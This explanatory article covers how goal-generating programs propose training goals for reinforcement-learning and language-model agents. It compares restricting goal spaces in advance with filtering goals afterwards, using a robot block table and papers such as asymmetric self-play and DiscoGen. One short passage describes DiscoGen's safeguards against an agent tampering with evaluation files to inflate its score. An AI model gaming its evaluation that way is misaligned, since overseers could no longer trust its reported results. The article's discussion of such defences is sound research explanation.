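# Goal validity and feasibility in automatically generated goal spaces: restricting goals in advance or filtering them afterwards

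## What makes a goal valid, feasible or acceptable

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and sometimes receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, so that the agent collects more reward. Usually the reward function stays fixed and the agent learns one task. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the policy takes a goal as well as an observation, and the reward depends on whether the agent reaches that goal, so the agent can learn many tasks with one policy.

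In a growing number of systems, another program generates the agent's goals. It can propose far more goals than people could write, but some will be meaningless, some impossible, and some that the designers would not want any agent to practise. Designers can exclude such goals before training begins, or let the program propose freely and reject the bad ones afterwards. To compare these approaches, we need to separate several questions that researchers often group under the word "valid".

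### Goals and success tests

The example throughout is a robot arm at a table with a few blocks on it. It comes from *Asymmetric Self-Play for Automatic Goal Discovery in Robotic Manipulation*, in which Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) trained a simulated arm to rearrange objects. A goal is a desired position and orientation for every block, and the policy receives it as part of its observation at every step. The arm passes the success test if each block's centre is less than 4 centimetres from its target and its rotation is less than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) off.

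The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal as a pair (z, R), where z is a compact description of the goal and R is a function that measures whether, or how nearly, the agent has achieved it. In the block table example, z is a list of coordinates and angles, and R is the check just described. But z can also be a sentence, such as "stack the red block on the blue one", in which case R has to test whether a given arrangement satisfies the sentence.

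*Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2018) uses a very simple R. Each goal g picks out a set of states, S_g = {s : d(f(s), g) ≤ ε}. The function f keeps only the features of the state s that the goal is about (such as block positions but not the arm's joint angles), d is a distance, and ε is the tolerance. The reward is 1 when the agent enters S_g, which ends the attempt, and 0 before that. The expected total reward for an attempt of up to T steps therefore equals the probability of reaching the goal within T steps.

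Researchers call such rewards sparse, because the agent gets nothing for coming close. They are easy to define, since checking whether a tower is standing is much simpler than scoring progress towards one. But an agent that never reaches its goal gets 0 every time and has nothing to learn from, so the choice of training goals matters a great deal.

### Why another program sets the goals

People usually write the goals by hand when there are only a few tasks, but doing so for a wide range of tasks takes a lot of work. Drawing goals at random is easier but works badly. Plappert and colleagues point out that a program that places targets uniformly over the table is unlikely to produce a goal in which the gripper holds a block in the air. When they trained a policy directly on a fixed mix of pushing, flipping, lifting and stacking, it made no progress. Even with a hand-designed curriculum that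 went from easy to hard, it never learned to pick up or stack blocks.

A similar shortage arises in training language models. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (Wolf, Watts and colleagues, 2026) notes that a fixed set of tasks stops helping as the model improves, while naive automatic generation produces tasks that are trivial, impossible or ill-posed.

Systems usually split the work between a generator, which proposes goals, and a solver, which trains on them. The generator may be a neural network that outputs coordinates, a second robot policy that moves blocks and offers the result as a goal, or a language model that writes problems. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) describes a language-model generator whose next proposals depend on the solver's abilities. One model can also fill both roles. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), it writes small programming puzzles and then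 tries to solve them. Researchers also call the generator the setter, proposer, questioner, teacher, adversary or Alice, and the solver the student or Bob.

Some generators are rewarded when the solver fails. OpenAI's generator, for example, received 5 points for each goal the solver failed to achieve. Such a reward favours impossible goals unless something else in the system rules them out.

### Four tests for a goal

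Suppose a generator proposes these goals for the block table:

- Put the block where it belongs.
- Put a block's centre inside the solid wood of the tabletop.
- Build a tower of four blocks.
- Leave a block on the floor.

All of them are bad choices for a solver in its first hour of training, but for different reasons.

A goal is *well-formed* if it has a definite meaning and a test for whether the agent has met it. "Put the block where it belongs" is not well-formed, because nobody has specified which block or where it belongs, so no program can check whether the arm has done it. A generator that outputs coordinates always produces well-formed goals, since the distance check works for any numbers. A generator that writes sentences or exam questions can produce goals that are not well-formed. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, found ambiguous definitions, missing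 conditions and contradictory assumptions among the questions that a model had written for its own training. A contradictory goal can still be well-formed. "Red to the left of blue, and blue to the left of red" has a clear test, but every arrangement of blocks fails it, so the goal is well-formed and impossible. A maths question with contradictory premises may have no correct answer to test against, in which case it is not well-formed.

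*Automated Curricula Through Setter-Solver Interactions* (Racanière, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) describes training a generator to propose achievable goals. It defines a goal as *achievable* if some policy could reach it with non-zero probability, regardless of what the current solver can do. Placing the block inside the tabletop is not achievable under this definition because no policy can do it, even though the goal has coordinates and the check for success will run.

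Whether a goal is achievable depends on the starting state as well as the goal. A three-block tower is impossible in an episode that starts with two blocks. In one of Racanière and colleagues' environments, the simulator repainted a room in two random colours each episode, so the colours the agent could find in one episode barely overlapped with those in another. Whether a goal counts as reached also depends on the tolerance. Two blocks cannot share a centre, but both count as in place under a 4-centimetre tolerance if they are narrower than 8 centimetres and sit side by side.

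Looking at a goal does not always show whether it is feasible either. *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which the target lies beyond the robot arm's reach. The arm can still get a puck there by hitting it so that it slides and stops at the target.

If a goal only needs a non-zero probability of being reached to count as achievable, then it can qualify even if no amount of practice makes it more likely. An example is getting a dropped block to land on a chosen face, if it sometimes bounces that way. Florensa and colleagues make the stronger assumption that any reachable goal has a policy that reaches it reliably. This seems reasonable for most robot tasks, but Colas and colleagues point out that without it, success rate alone can't distinguish a goal reached by chance half the time from one that the solver has half learned.

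The tower of four is achievable by a good enough policy, but a solver that cannot yet pick up a block has practically no chance of building it. *Feasibility*, again following Racanière and colleagues, is the probability f, between 0 and 1, that the current solver achieves the goal. With Florensa and colleagues' reward, f equals the expected reward on that goal. Feasibility changes as the solver learns. Because it is a probability, calling a goal "currently feasible" requires a threshold, and researchers have chosen different ones. Florensa and colleagues aimed for goals with a success rate between 0.1 and 0.9, while Wolf and colleagues wanted maths and coding tasks that the solver gets right in one to three attempts out of eight.

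Systems estimate a goal's feasibility by letting the solver attempt it, but these estimates can be misleading. In *More* (2026), where a language model sets its own tasks, the generator gets no reward for a task that the solver fails in all eight attempts. A solver with a 10 per cent chance of success on each attempt will fail all eight about 43 per cent of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). Repeated failure is therefore weak evidence that a goal is impossible, whereas one genuine success proves that it is achievable. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) uses this asymmetry by requiring the generator to attempt its own task and making the state in which it finishes the solver's target.

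The last goal, putting the block on the floor, is well-formed if the coordinates extend past the table's edge. It is achievable, since the arm only has to push the block. It is probably more feasible than the tower, because even an untrained arm will sometimes knock a block off the table. But the designers do not want it. A goal is *acceptable* if the designers are willing to train an agent to achieve it. They may reject a goal because it is dangerous or just because it is useless. Racanière and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that learns to do flips, which would be difficult and novel but of little benefit to anyone. OpenAI excluded goals off the table because they "might be tricky to solve". A team with people standing near the table would have a more serious reason, since a falling block could hurt someone. Because acceptability is the designers' decision, two teams with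 the same arm could accept different goals, even though physics determines which goals the arm can achieve.

Each of the four goals fails at a different point, so passing one test does not guarantee passing the next. Passing a later test can, however, imply passing an earlier one. Any goal with feasibility above zero is achievable, and a goal with no success test cannot be achieved in any sense that training could use. Acceptability is independent of both achievability and feasibility. Designers may accept a goal that turns out to be impossible, such as a tower taller than the arm can reach, and a solver may be very good at a goal they would forbid. Even an accurate measure of difficulty therefore cannot by itself exclude forbidden goals, such as those that put blocks on the floor.

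### Precision and coverage

Let U be the set of goals that training can use after the designers apply any rules, and let V be the set of goals that are achievable and acceptable. *Precision* is the share of U that lies in V, or |U ∩ V| / |U|. *Coverage* is the share of V that lies in U, or |U ∩ V| / |V|.

As an invented example, suppose a generator can express 10,000 arrangements of the blocks, of which 2,000 are achievable and acceptable. A strict rule that permits only single blocks lying flat near the middle of the table might admit 400 goals, all of them good, which gives a precision of 100 per cent and a coverage of 20 per cent. A loose rule that admits 4,000 goals, of which 1,800 are good, has a precision of 45 per cent and a coverage of 90 per cent. Neither figure depends on feasibility. The tower of four, for example, belongs to V from the start of training, long before the solver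 can build it.

Real positions are continuous, so one compares volumes or sampling probabilities instead of counts. Florensa and colleagues used a toy world in which a point can move only within a strip that fills 20 per cent of a square. Sampling goals uniformly from the whole square gives complete coverage and a precision of about 20 per cent (nothing in that world is unacceptable). When they added dimensions, the reachable share shrank and uniform sampling did worse.

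Precision is easier to estimate than coverage, because one can inspect a sample of goals. Li and colleagues had a stronger model judge 200 questions from each of five rounds of R-Zero, an earlier self-training system. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5 to 39.5 per cent. Estimating coverage requires knowing V, and often nobody does. In the colour-finding tasks of Racanière and colleagues, shadows and colour averaging prevented the researchers from knowing which colours were achievable. They tested the solver on every colour the generator could express, most of them impossible, and reported results as a percentage of the best score observed.

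### The same words in different papers

None of these terms has a standard definition. "Valid" can refer to three different tests, depending on the paper, and "feasible" and "coverage" also vary in meaning.

| Word | Source | Meaning there | Nearest term above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| valid | Racanière and colleagues | some policy has a non-zero chance of success | achievable |
| valid | Plappert and colleagues, 2021 | an object has moved and every object is on the table | passes the designers' rules |
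| valid | Zhao and colleagues | the proposed program runs and returns an output | well-formed |
| valid | Wolf and colleagues | the task can be executed or graded | well-formed |
| feasible | Racanière and colleagues | the present solver's probability of success | feasibility |
| feasible | Florensa and colleagues | reachable at all in the environment | achievable |
| coverage | Racanière and colleagues | entropy, or spread, of the generated goals | none |
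| coverage | Florensa and colleagues | average success rate over all test goals | none |

The block on the floor shows how much these uses can differ. In OpenAI's system the generator pushed the block there itself, so a route to the goal exists. Racanière and colleagues would therefore call the goal valid, but it is invalid under OpenAI's rules. A goal in which nothing has moved is also invalid under those rules, even though the solver succeeds by doing nothing and the goal's feasibility is therefore 1.

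In recent work on language models, "valid" usually means well-formed and checkable. The gate in *More*, for instance, requires that a task can be parsed, executes and gives the same result every time. A task can pass such a gate and still be far too hard for the solver, or be something nobody should train a model to do. Other systems combine validity, feasibility and acceptability into one score. The grading prompt in *Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback* (2026) gives a score from 1 to 3 to any question that is unsolvable, contradictory, unsafe or incoherent, and lists "feasible" among the qualities of a top-scoring one. A score of 2 alone therefore doesn't show whether a question is unsafe or incoherent. Percentages of "valid" goals from different papers can't be compared without checking what each paper counted as valid.

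### Two places to apply a rule

Designers can restrict the goal space in advance, so that the generator cannot express a goal they have ruled out. On the block table, they might define targets only within the table's edges and the gripper's reach. Colas and colleagues found that most of the systems they surveyed used a bounded space like this, in which every point counts as a valid goal. Designers can also let the generator propose or reach a goal freely, then apply a post-hoc filter that discards the goal if it breaks a rule. In OpenAI's system, the generator moved the blocks for a fixed number of steps, and the solver started only after the program had checked that something had moved and that no block had fallen off the table.

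## Defining the goal space before training

To restrict goals in advance, a team has to define the goal space before the solver takes its first action. For the block table, this means deciding which variables a goal may include, what range each may take, how a goal may combine them, what counts as success, and how often the generator picks each goal. Each of these decisions depends on somebody's view of what the arm ought to learn.

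### Five decisions about the block table

OpenAI's goals specify only the blocks' positions and rotations. They leave out the arm's joint angles, the speed of the blocks and the route they took. Choosing which variables to include means judging which ones matter, and including one can be a mistake. Åström, Topp and Malec (2025), in *Environment Agnostic Goal-Conditioning, A Study of Reward-Free Autonomous Learning*, did without a designed goal space and let agents use any complete observation as a goal. In one of their test problems, a car in a valley has to build up enough momentum to climb a hill. The real task is to get past a certain position at any speed, but each observation contains both position and velocity, so every goal also included a particular speed. The agent therefore got no credit for many successful climbs. A block-table goal that included the arm's joint angles would have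 the same defect, because an attempt could put the block in place and still fail because the arm was in the wrong pose.

Fewer variables and tighter bounds also make learning easier. Plappert and colleagues mention that their hand-picked mix of block tasks became easier when they ignored rotation and used a smaller table.

Bounds at the table's edge and surface rule out goals that place blocks on the floor or inside the table. Plappert and colleagues also defined a placement area, a fixed volume within the view of the robot's camera, and penalised the generator for goals outside it. A designer could instead define goals only inside this area, so that the arm doesn't practise placements the camera can't see. However, limits on single variables can't exclude bad combinations, such as two blocks that are each within bounds but overlap.

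Combinations are the business of a grammar or template. Coordinates treat all arrangements alike, whereas a template such as "put X on Y" picks out the ones that people care about. With four blocks, this template gives 12 goals, and joining three of them with "and" can describe the tower of four. It can also produce "red on blue and blue on red", which a program can reject by looking for loops. The judgement here is about which relations deserve a word. If the grammar has "on" and "left of" but nothing for "leaning against", the arm will never get a leaning block as a goal, even if it produces one by accident every day. (Some agents imagine new goals by recombining the words of a grammar, but they too depend on the words they start with.)

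The success test then determines what the solver must do to reach a goal given in words or numbers. OpenAI's pushing task allowed any face of the block to point upwards, while its flipping task put a letter on each face and required every letter to match, so the same target position required different skills. The solver earned 1 point for each block that reached its target, lost it if the block later moved away, and earned 5 more once all the blocks were in place together. Under this test, a tower passes even if the gripper is still steadying it, so a designer who wants towers that stand by themselves has to add that condition.

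The last decision is the sampling distribution. Even uniform sampling favours some kinds of goal over others. Plappert and colleagues remarked that placing objects uniformly on the table rarely produces an interesting goal. Sampling from the space above the table as well helps less than one might expect. Suppose that the centres of two blocks can be anywhere in a volume 60 centimetres long, 60 wide and 40 high. The chance that the first target is within 4 centimetres of resting height is about 1 in 10, and the chance that the second is within 4 centimetres of the position directly on top of the first is about 1 in 540. Even ignoring rotation, only about one sample in 5,000 is a neat two-block tower, and most of the others have blocks hovering in mid-air.

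With templates, the designer can decide that a third of goals should be towers. To do so, the designer must judge which skills matter and when the solver is ready for them. These judgments are easy to get wrong. In OpenAI's tabletop experiments, for example, hand-designed curricula performed worse than self-play. Designers who know roughly which goals they want can also steer a learned generator with a distribution of desired goals, as Racanière and colleagues did.

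### The arithmetic of sampling

Suppose that a goal has d independent dimensions and that half of the range in each is achievable. A uniformly sampled goal is achievable only if it falls in the achievable half of every dimension, which happens with probability (1/2)^d. A goal for one block, with three position coordinates and three angles, has d = 6, so 1 sample in 64 is achievable. With two blocks, d = 12 and only 1 sample in 4,096 is achievable.

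Half is an arbitrary figure, and a careful designer will do better. But if a share p of each of d dimensions is achievable, the usable share of the whole space is p^d, which still shrinks quickly as d grows. OpenAI's larger experiment used up to ten objects. Ten objects with six coordinates each give 60 dimensions, and even if 95 per cent of every dimension were achievable, fewer than 5 per cent of samples would be. These figures show only how the problem grows, because they treat the dimensions as independent, whereas one block's possible positions depend on where the others are.

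In small spaces, the waste may hardly matter. One of the environments that Åström and colleagues used, Cliff Walking, is a grid of 48 squares, ten of which the agent can never occupy because stepping on them sends it back to the start. About a fifth of uniformly sampled goals were therefore impossible, but the agent still quickly learned to reach all of the other 38 squares, as did agents that chose their goals by novelty or by success rate. All of them used hindsight experience replay, which treats the states an agent reached as though they had been its goals, so even an attempt at an impossible goal taught them something. This is good evidence that agents can tolerate a fifth of their goals being impossible on a small grid, but it is little evidence that they could do so in a space with 60 dimensions.

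How the designers find out that a goal is impossible also matters. A program can generate a thousand sets of coordinates and discard those with overlapping blocks before the arm moves. If the only way to find out is to let the solver try, a thousand impossible goals lead to a thousand failed attempts. Impossible goals therefore waste the most attempts when nobody can write down why they are impossible, as with a stack that looks sound but always topples.

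### What designers gain and lose

The main practical advantage of a designed goal space is being able to inspect a goal before anyone acts on it. The exclusions also hold whatever the generator is rewarded for, so even an adversarial generator has no coordinates to specify a block on the floor. But the exclusions apply only to goals, and the solver may still knock a block off the table while building a permitted tower.

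But the designers have to foresee everything worth learning. OpenAI's generator, which moved the blocks itself, sometimes lifted several at once. A goal space made from the team's four hand-written types of block task would have missed such goals. These omissions are also hard to notice, because there is no record of goals that the space cannot express. A post-hoc filter can keep a list of the goals it rejected, which someone can check for mistakes.

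### Proto-goals

Designers often know which parts of an observation matter without knowing which goals are worth pursuing. In the method from *Scaling Goal-based Exploration via Pruning Proto-goals* (Bagaria, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), designers specify a very large but meaningful set of candidate events, called proto-goals, and the agent prunes the set as it learns. This is a compromise between hand-picking a few goals, which makes an agent narrow, and treating every state it encounters as a goal, which loses most of the benefit of having goals.

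Formally, a proto-goal is a function b(s, a, s′) that equals 1 if a particular event happens when the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′, and 0 otherwise. Pairing it with a discount γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far ahead the agent looks, turns it into a goal with a sparse reward, which the agent receives when b = 1. On the block table, the proto-goals might include "the gripper is holding something", "red is touching blue" and "the lamp above the table is on". Many proto-goals will be useless, which is acceptable at this stage.

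To prune the set, the agent estimates two quantities for each goal g from its stored experience. V_seek(s, g) is the value of trying to reach g from state s, with a reward of 1 for getting there. It is roughly the probability of success, discounted for delay. V_avoid(s, g) is the value of trying to avoid g, with a reward of −1 if g happens anyway, so −V_avoid is the discounted probability of running into g by accident. A goal stays in the space if it passes three tests:

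- Observed: N(g) > 0, where N(g) is the number of times the event has happened so far.
- Reachable: max_s V_seek(s, g) > τ₁, where s ranges over stored states.
- Controllable: E_s[V_seek(s, g)] − E_s[−V_avoid(s, g)] ≥ τ₂, where E_s is the average over states.

The designers choose the thresholds τ₁ and τ₂. (Bagaria and colleagues write the last test with "<" instead, as the condition that marks a goal as uncontrollable.) If the lamp flickers at random and the agent sees it lit with probability 0.5 whether it seeks or avoids this, the difference is 0 and the lit lamp is removed as a goal. If a policy that seeks to hold a block succeeds with probability 0.6, and one that avoids it still holds a block with probability 0.05, the difference is 0.55 and the goal is kept.

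Requiring that a goal has been observed is much stricter than requiring that it is achievable. The tower of four is achievable from the start, but it cannot enter this goal space until one has appeared. Coverage therefore starts low and grows as the agent explores. The controllability test is needed because events can happen without the agent's influence.

These estimates must take little compute because there may be thousands of proto-goals. Bagaria and colleagues used a simple linear method on a small sample of the stored experience and refreshed the results about ten times a minute. They accepted some inaccuracy because the estimates only remove goals and never control the agent's actions. In three small tests, the method correctly identified events outside the agent's control: a fixed feature, a running timer and random flashing pixels. Its accuracy depended on how much data it had.

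The agent then samples the remaining goals in proportion to R(g) + 1/√N(g). The relevance term, R(g), is the average reward from the environment's own task on the steps where g happened. The novelty term is 1/√N(g), where N(g) is the number of times g has happened. Among goals that have never coincided with a task reward, one that has happened 4 times gets a weight of 0.5 and one that has happened 100 times gets 0.1. The agent accounts for feasibility when it chooses which goal to pursue. It draws several goals by novelty and takes the one it is most likely to reach from where it is.

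The agent can also expand the space by combining goals. Once it succeeds at each of two goals more than 60 per cent of the time, it joins them with "and" and puts the result through the same tests. For example, after learning to fetch a key and to reach a door, it can consider reaching the door with the key. The designers therefore need to supply only the components of useful goals.

Bagaria and colleagues tried the method in three environments. In SparseTaxi, a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid must collect a passenger and deliver them to one of four destinations, and the only positive reward comes at the end. Each of the 34 proto-goals specified a location for the taxi, the passenger or the destination. The goal space at first contained only taxi locations and later included passenger locations too. It never included the destination, which the agent cannot change. Over 20 runs, the agent learned the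 task faster and more reliably than a standard learner that explored by sometimes acting at random.

The second environment was MiniHack, a set of puzzles based on the game NetHack, in which the proto-goals were words in the game's text messages. The player has to cross a river by pushing boulders into the water to form a bridge. The agent beat the same learner without proto-goals in all six versions, though it did worse as the number of monsters rose. Its goal space came to include the word "water", which appears both when a boulder goes into the river and when the player falls in and sinks. Drowning is observed, reachable and controllable, so it passes all three tests. The agent later formed the more useful goal "boulder and water". The tests find events that the agent can bring about, so anyone who prefers some of those events to others has to specify that separately.

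The third was a level of Baba Is You, a puzzle game in which the player changes the rules by pushing words around. The agent had to push a word into place to create a way of winning, then touch the right block. Its basic learner never received any reward here, so the comparison was with Agent57, a stronger agent designed for exploration. The proto-goal agent learned the level, while Agent57 made no progress within 200 million frames. This is impressive, but the comparison is not quite fair, because people had picked out a list of objects and positions for the proto-goal agent. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that Agent57 needs no such list and that, with careful tuning, it does eventually start to make progress. A good goal space was also not enough on its own. An agent that never acted on the task's own reward during training failed the final evaluation, and acting on that reward 10 per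 cent of the time worked best.

### Learning from the goals people invent

Designers can collect example goals from people and fit a model to them instead of writing down what makes a goal worthwhile. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) put participants in a simulated child's bedroom full of balls, blocks and furniture and asked each to invent a single-player game with a scoring system. They kept 98 games after removing duplicates, unclear entries and games that broke the instructions.

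They translated each game by hand into a small programming language. Each program has sections for how to play and how to score, and it may also describe how to set up the room and when the game ends. An interpreter program reads a recording of someone's actions and calculates the score. The success test is therefore part of the goal, and it can cover a sequence of events, such as throwing a ball from the rug and having it land in the bin.

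Participants' games showed a good deal of common sense. They threw balls and stacked blocks, a few threw blocks, and nobody tried to stack balls. But the language's grammar also permits programs that require improbable or impossible things, so Davidson and colleagues trained a fitness model to tell good programs from bad ones.

The model turns a game g into a list φ(g) of 89 numbers and scores the game as f(g) = θ · φ(g), a weighted sum with learned weights θ. Some of the numbers describe the program's size, some its logic, and some how well its parts fit together. Two measure feasibility as the share of a game's conditions that somebody satisfied at least once in 382 recordings of participants in the room. Davidson and colleagues admit that this is a rough guide. A possible feat that nobody tried counts against a game as much as an impossible one.

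To train the weights they needed bad games, which they made by damaging good ones. They deleted a random part of a program and let the grammar grow something new in its place, 1,024 times for each game, for a total of 100,352. The result usually obeyed the grammar but made little sense. For a human game g⁺ and K damaged games g₁⁻, …, g_K⁻, training minimises

L = −log [ exp f(g⁺) / ( exp f(g⁺) + Σₖ exp f(gₖ⁻) ) ],

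which is small when the human game scores well above the damaged ones.

An evolutionary search then altered and recombined programs to find high-scoring games of many kinds. It sorted the games into 2,000 cells by features such as how many throwing or stacking goals they contained, and kept the best game in each cell. A check of 21 properties removed incoherent programs, such as those that defined an object but never used it. The 98 human games occupied 47 of the cells. Of the 2,000 generated games, 1,889 scored higher than the lowest-scoring human game.

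To test whether people would agree with the model's scores, Davidson and colleagues asked 100 raters to judge games without knowing where they came from. They collected 892 evaluations of three groups: human games, generated games from the same cells ("matched"), and generated games from cells with no human example ("unmatched"). The table gives the estimated differences from human games, on the scale of the statistical model rather than in rating points. A positive number means raters preferred the human games.

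| Quality | Human minus matched | Human minus unmatched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understandable | 0.00 | 1.04 |
| Fun to play | 0.14 | 1.02 |
| Creative | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| Human-like | 0.20 | 1.40 |

None of the differences in the middle column is statistically significant, but all those in the last column are, except for creativity. So the model can produce new games about as good as people's when it stays near the kinds people invented, but it does noticeably worse elsewhere. The gap may be larger than these figures show, because the analysis left out the ten unmatched games with the lowest fitness. Games with higher fitness were also rated less creative, which Davidson and colleagues take as a sign that the model favours typical games.

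Human examples thus seem to improve precision near what people already do, but reduce coverage somewhat. The raters read descriptions of the games without playing them, and nobody trained a solver on the games, so it is still unknown how useful such goals are for training.

### DiscoGen

*Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same design steps to a very different kind of goal. Its generator, DiscoGen, creates tasks in which AI agents try to invent better machine-learning algorithms. A short configuration file specifies each task through seven choices: the field of machine learning, the parts of the algorithm the agent may rewrite, the datasets it can experiment on, the hidden datasets for the final test, the type of model (where the field offers several), the measure of success, and whether the agent starts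 from working code or an empty template. In one example, the agent has to write a loss function and a network for reinforcement learning. It can experiment in two simulated environments, and the result is tested in two others.

The number of possible tasks follows from the template. For a field with m rewritable parts, d datasets and b model types, it is

N = 2 · 3 · b · (2^m − 1) · (3^d − 2^(d+1) + 1).

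The factors 2 and 3 are the numbers of starting points and measures of success. Each part is either open or fixed, and the −1 removes the case where every part is fixed. Each dataset is used for practice, used for testing or left out, which gives 3^d arrangements, and the remaining terms remove the arrangements with no practice data or no test data. Image classification, with m = 4, d = 9 and b = 1, has 1,679,400 tasks. One field, where the agent also works with different base models, needs a slightly different formula. The 14 fields have 99,299,115,384 tasks in total.

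About 98 per cent of the 99 billion tasks belong to one field, multi-agent reinforcement learning, because it has 17 datasets and each extra dataset nearly triples the count. The median field has 59,622 tasks. Sampling uniformly over tasks would almost always pick the same field, so Goldie and colleagues recommend choosing the field first and then the task. They also found that agents' rankings varied a good deal from task to task, so the tasks are not mere copies of one another, although all of them are variations on 14 problems chosen by humans.

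Keeping the tasks well-formed is easy. In their main training experiment, Goldie and colleagues assigned each dataset at random to practice (40 per cent), testing (40 per cent) or neither (20 per cent), and gave each part a 30 per cent chance of being open. They discarded and redrew any configuration that had no open part, no practice data or no test data. At these probabilities, about half of all draws fail for a field with five parts and three datasets. This is strictly a post-hoc filter inside a designed space, but it takes almost no compute because the program only has to read the configuration.

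The tasks are achievable largely because of the code that people supplied. Every part that the agent may rewrite already has a standard version, so a working solution (code that runs and returns a result) exists even if the agent can't find it. For every task in a fixed test set drawn from the same space, at least one of three language models produced a working solution. Many attempts failed, though. The best model succeeded in 71 per cent of attempts when one part was open to rewriting and 41 per cent when all were, so designers can adjust difficulty by changing the number of open parts. The models' algorithms were usually worse than the standard ones.

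DiscoGen also makes it harder for an agent to score well by tampering with the evaluation. It creates the hidden test only after the agent has finished, and it overwrites every file that the agent had no permission to change.

There is some evidence that the variety is useful. Goldie and colleagues had a language model improve an agent's instructions over 30 rounds, using 1, 5, 10 or 30 tasks. On new tasks from the same fields, the agent's rating on hidden datasets rose from 965 with one task to 1,067 with 30. In four fields not used in the tuning, it rose from 983 to 1,024, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. The experiment changed only the agent's instructions, not the model, and 30 tasks is a tiny sample of the space.

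DiscoGen has no separate test for acceptability. Goldie and colleagues argue that every task is limited in scope and uses code that people selected, and they do not believe the current 14 fields could produce an unsafe task. They hope other researchers will contribute more fields, and someone will have to judge the safety of each new one.

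## Letting a generator reach goals and rejecting some afterwards

A designed goal space leaves out whatever its designers did not think of. The generator can instead act in the environment, and the state it ends up in becomes the solver's goal. Designers then only have to reject the goals they don't want. They don't have to describe goals in advance or work out which ones are possible, because the generator has already reached each of them.

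### Asymmetric self-play

Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, introduced this method. Two policies, Alice and Bob, take turns controlling the same body. Alice is the generator and Bob is the solver. One round goes as follows:

1. Alice starts in a state s₀ and acts until she chooses a special "stop" action or runs out of time.
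2. Bob receives a target state. In the *repeat* version, the program resets the environment to s₀, and Bob has to reach the state in which Alice stopped. In the *reverse* version there is no reset, and Bob has to get from Alice's final state back to s₀.
3. Bob acts until he reaches the target or runs out of time.
4. Both policies receive a reward, and training adjusts them.

The rewards depend on t_A and t_B, the number of steps that Alice and Bob took:

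R_B = −γ t_B

R_A = γ max(0, t_B − t_A)

γ only scales the rewards. An episode lasts at most t_max steps, so if Bob fails, t_B = t_max − t_A. Bob gets a higher reward for finishing quickly, and Alice gets a higher reward when he takes longer than she did.

Alice's steps reduce her reward, which discourages long and complicated tasks. In one of the maze experiments, t_max was 80 and γ was 0.1. If Alice spends 10 steps on a task that Bob fails, t_B = 70 and she receives 6. If she spends 30 steps, t_B = 50 and she receives 2. If she spends 40 or more, she receives nothing. Among the tasks that Bob fails, the shortest give her the largest reward, so her best strategy is to find the simplest task that he still cannot do.

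Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that, in a small idealised world, Bob can get from any state to any other as fast as possible once neither policy can improve while the other stays fixed. If Alice earned a reward on some task, Bob would have to be slower than her there, and he could improve by taking the quickest route. So Alice earns nothing. But if Bob were slower than the quickest route on any task, Alice could earn a reward by setting that task and taking the quickest route herself. Bob must therefore be as fast as possible on every task. The argument assumes a finite number of states, predictable effects of actions, starting states that cover the whole world, and policies that store a separate choice for every pair of current state and target. They say they cannot guarantee anything when neural networks replace these tables.

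The game produced tasks of growing difficulty. In a maze with a key, a door and a light switch, Alice at first touched no objects, then one, and later two or three in the same turn. A random policy in her place never used more than one object. In a long corridor, a random Alice helped Bob at the beginning but held him back later, because she never wandered far enough to give him a long journey.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues compare asymmetric self-play with an earlier method by Baranes and Oudeyer, which divides the goal space into regions and picks goals from those where the learner is improving fastest. The earlier method requires a goal space that a program can partition and sample. Asymmetric self-play does not, because Alice's actions produce the goals, but it does need an environment that is reversible or resettable.

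On a physical block table, the repeat version would require someone to return every block to its starting position before each of Bob's turns. Plappert and colleagues list this as a limitation of their system, which they trained only in simulation, where a reset is easy. The reverse version needs no reset, but it fails when Alice does something that can't be undone. For example, she can push a block off the table, and the arm may be unable to pick it up. Even when undoing an action is possible, it may be much easier or harder than doing it. For the problem of a car climbing out of a valley, Sukhbaatar and colleagues used only the repeat version, because rolling back down is far easier than climbing.

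Designers also still have to write the success test and decide which parts of Alice's chosen final state count. For a simulated swimming worm, Bob only had to match Alice's location. In the strategy game StarCraft, where matching the whole state of the game is almost impossible, he needed at least as many minerals as she had and at least as many units of each kind.

### OpenAI's rules

Plappert and colleagues used the repeat version to train the arm at the block table. Alice and Bob each had a separate copy of the simulation. In the block experiments, Alice acted for a fixed 100 steps, and Bob had up to 200 steps per object. Alice could set up to five goals in an episode, each building on her previous arrangement.

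After each of Alice's turns, the program checked her final state in this order:

1. Has any object moved by more than the tolerance of the success test? If not, the goal is invalid and the episode ends.
2. Are all the objects on the table? If not, the goal is invalid and the episode ends.
3. Are any objects outside the placement area, which is the space that the gripper can reach and the camera can see? If so, Alice loses 3 points, but the goal stands and Bob attempts it.

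Alice's reward for one turn depends on the outcome of these checks and on Bob's attempt:

| Alice's goal | Bob fails | Bob succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inside the placement area | 1 + 5 = 6 | 1 |
| Outside the placement area | 1 − 3 + 5 = 3 | 1 − 3 = −2 |
| Invalid | 0 (Bob does not play) | 0 (Bob does not play) |

This reward is simpler than the 2017 one because it no longer depends on Bob's speed. Plappert and colleagues also tried a time-based version, which performed about the same.

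"Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation" claims in its abstract that the method discovers "highly diverse and complex goals without any human priors". This is too strong, because people decided that an unmoved block or a block on the floor is a worthless goal, that blocks should stay where the camera can see them, and that goals consist of positions and rotations. The conclusion's narrower claim, that the method works without prior knowledge of the target tasks, seems right. The three checks don't cover towers, lifting or how hard a goal should be, and Alice still had to discover these on its own.

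### When a penalised goal pays

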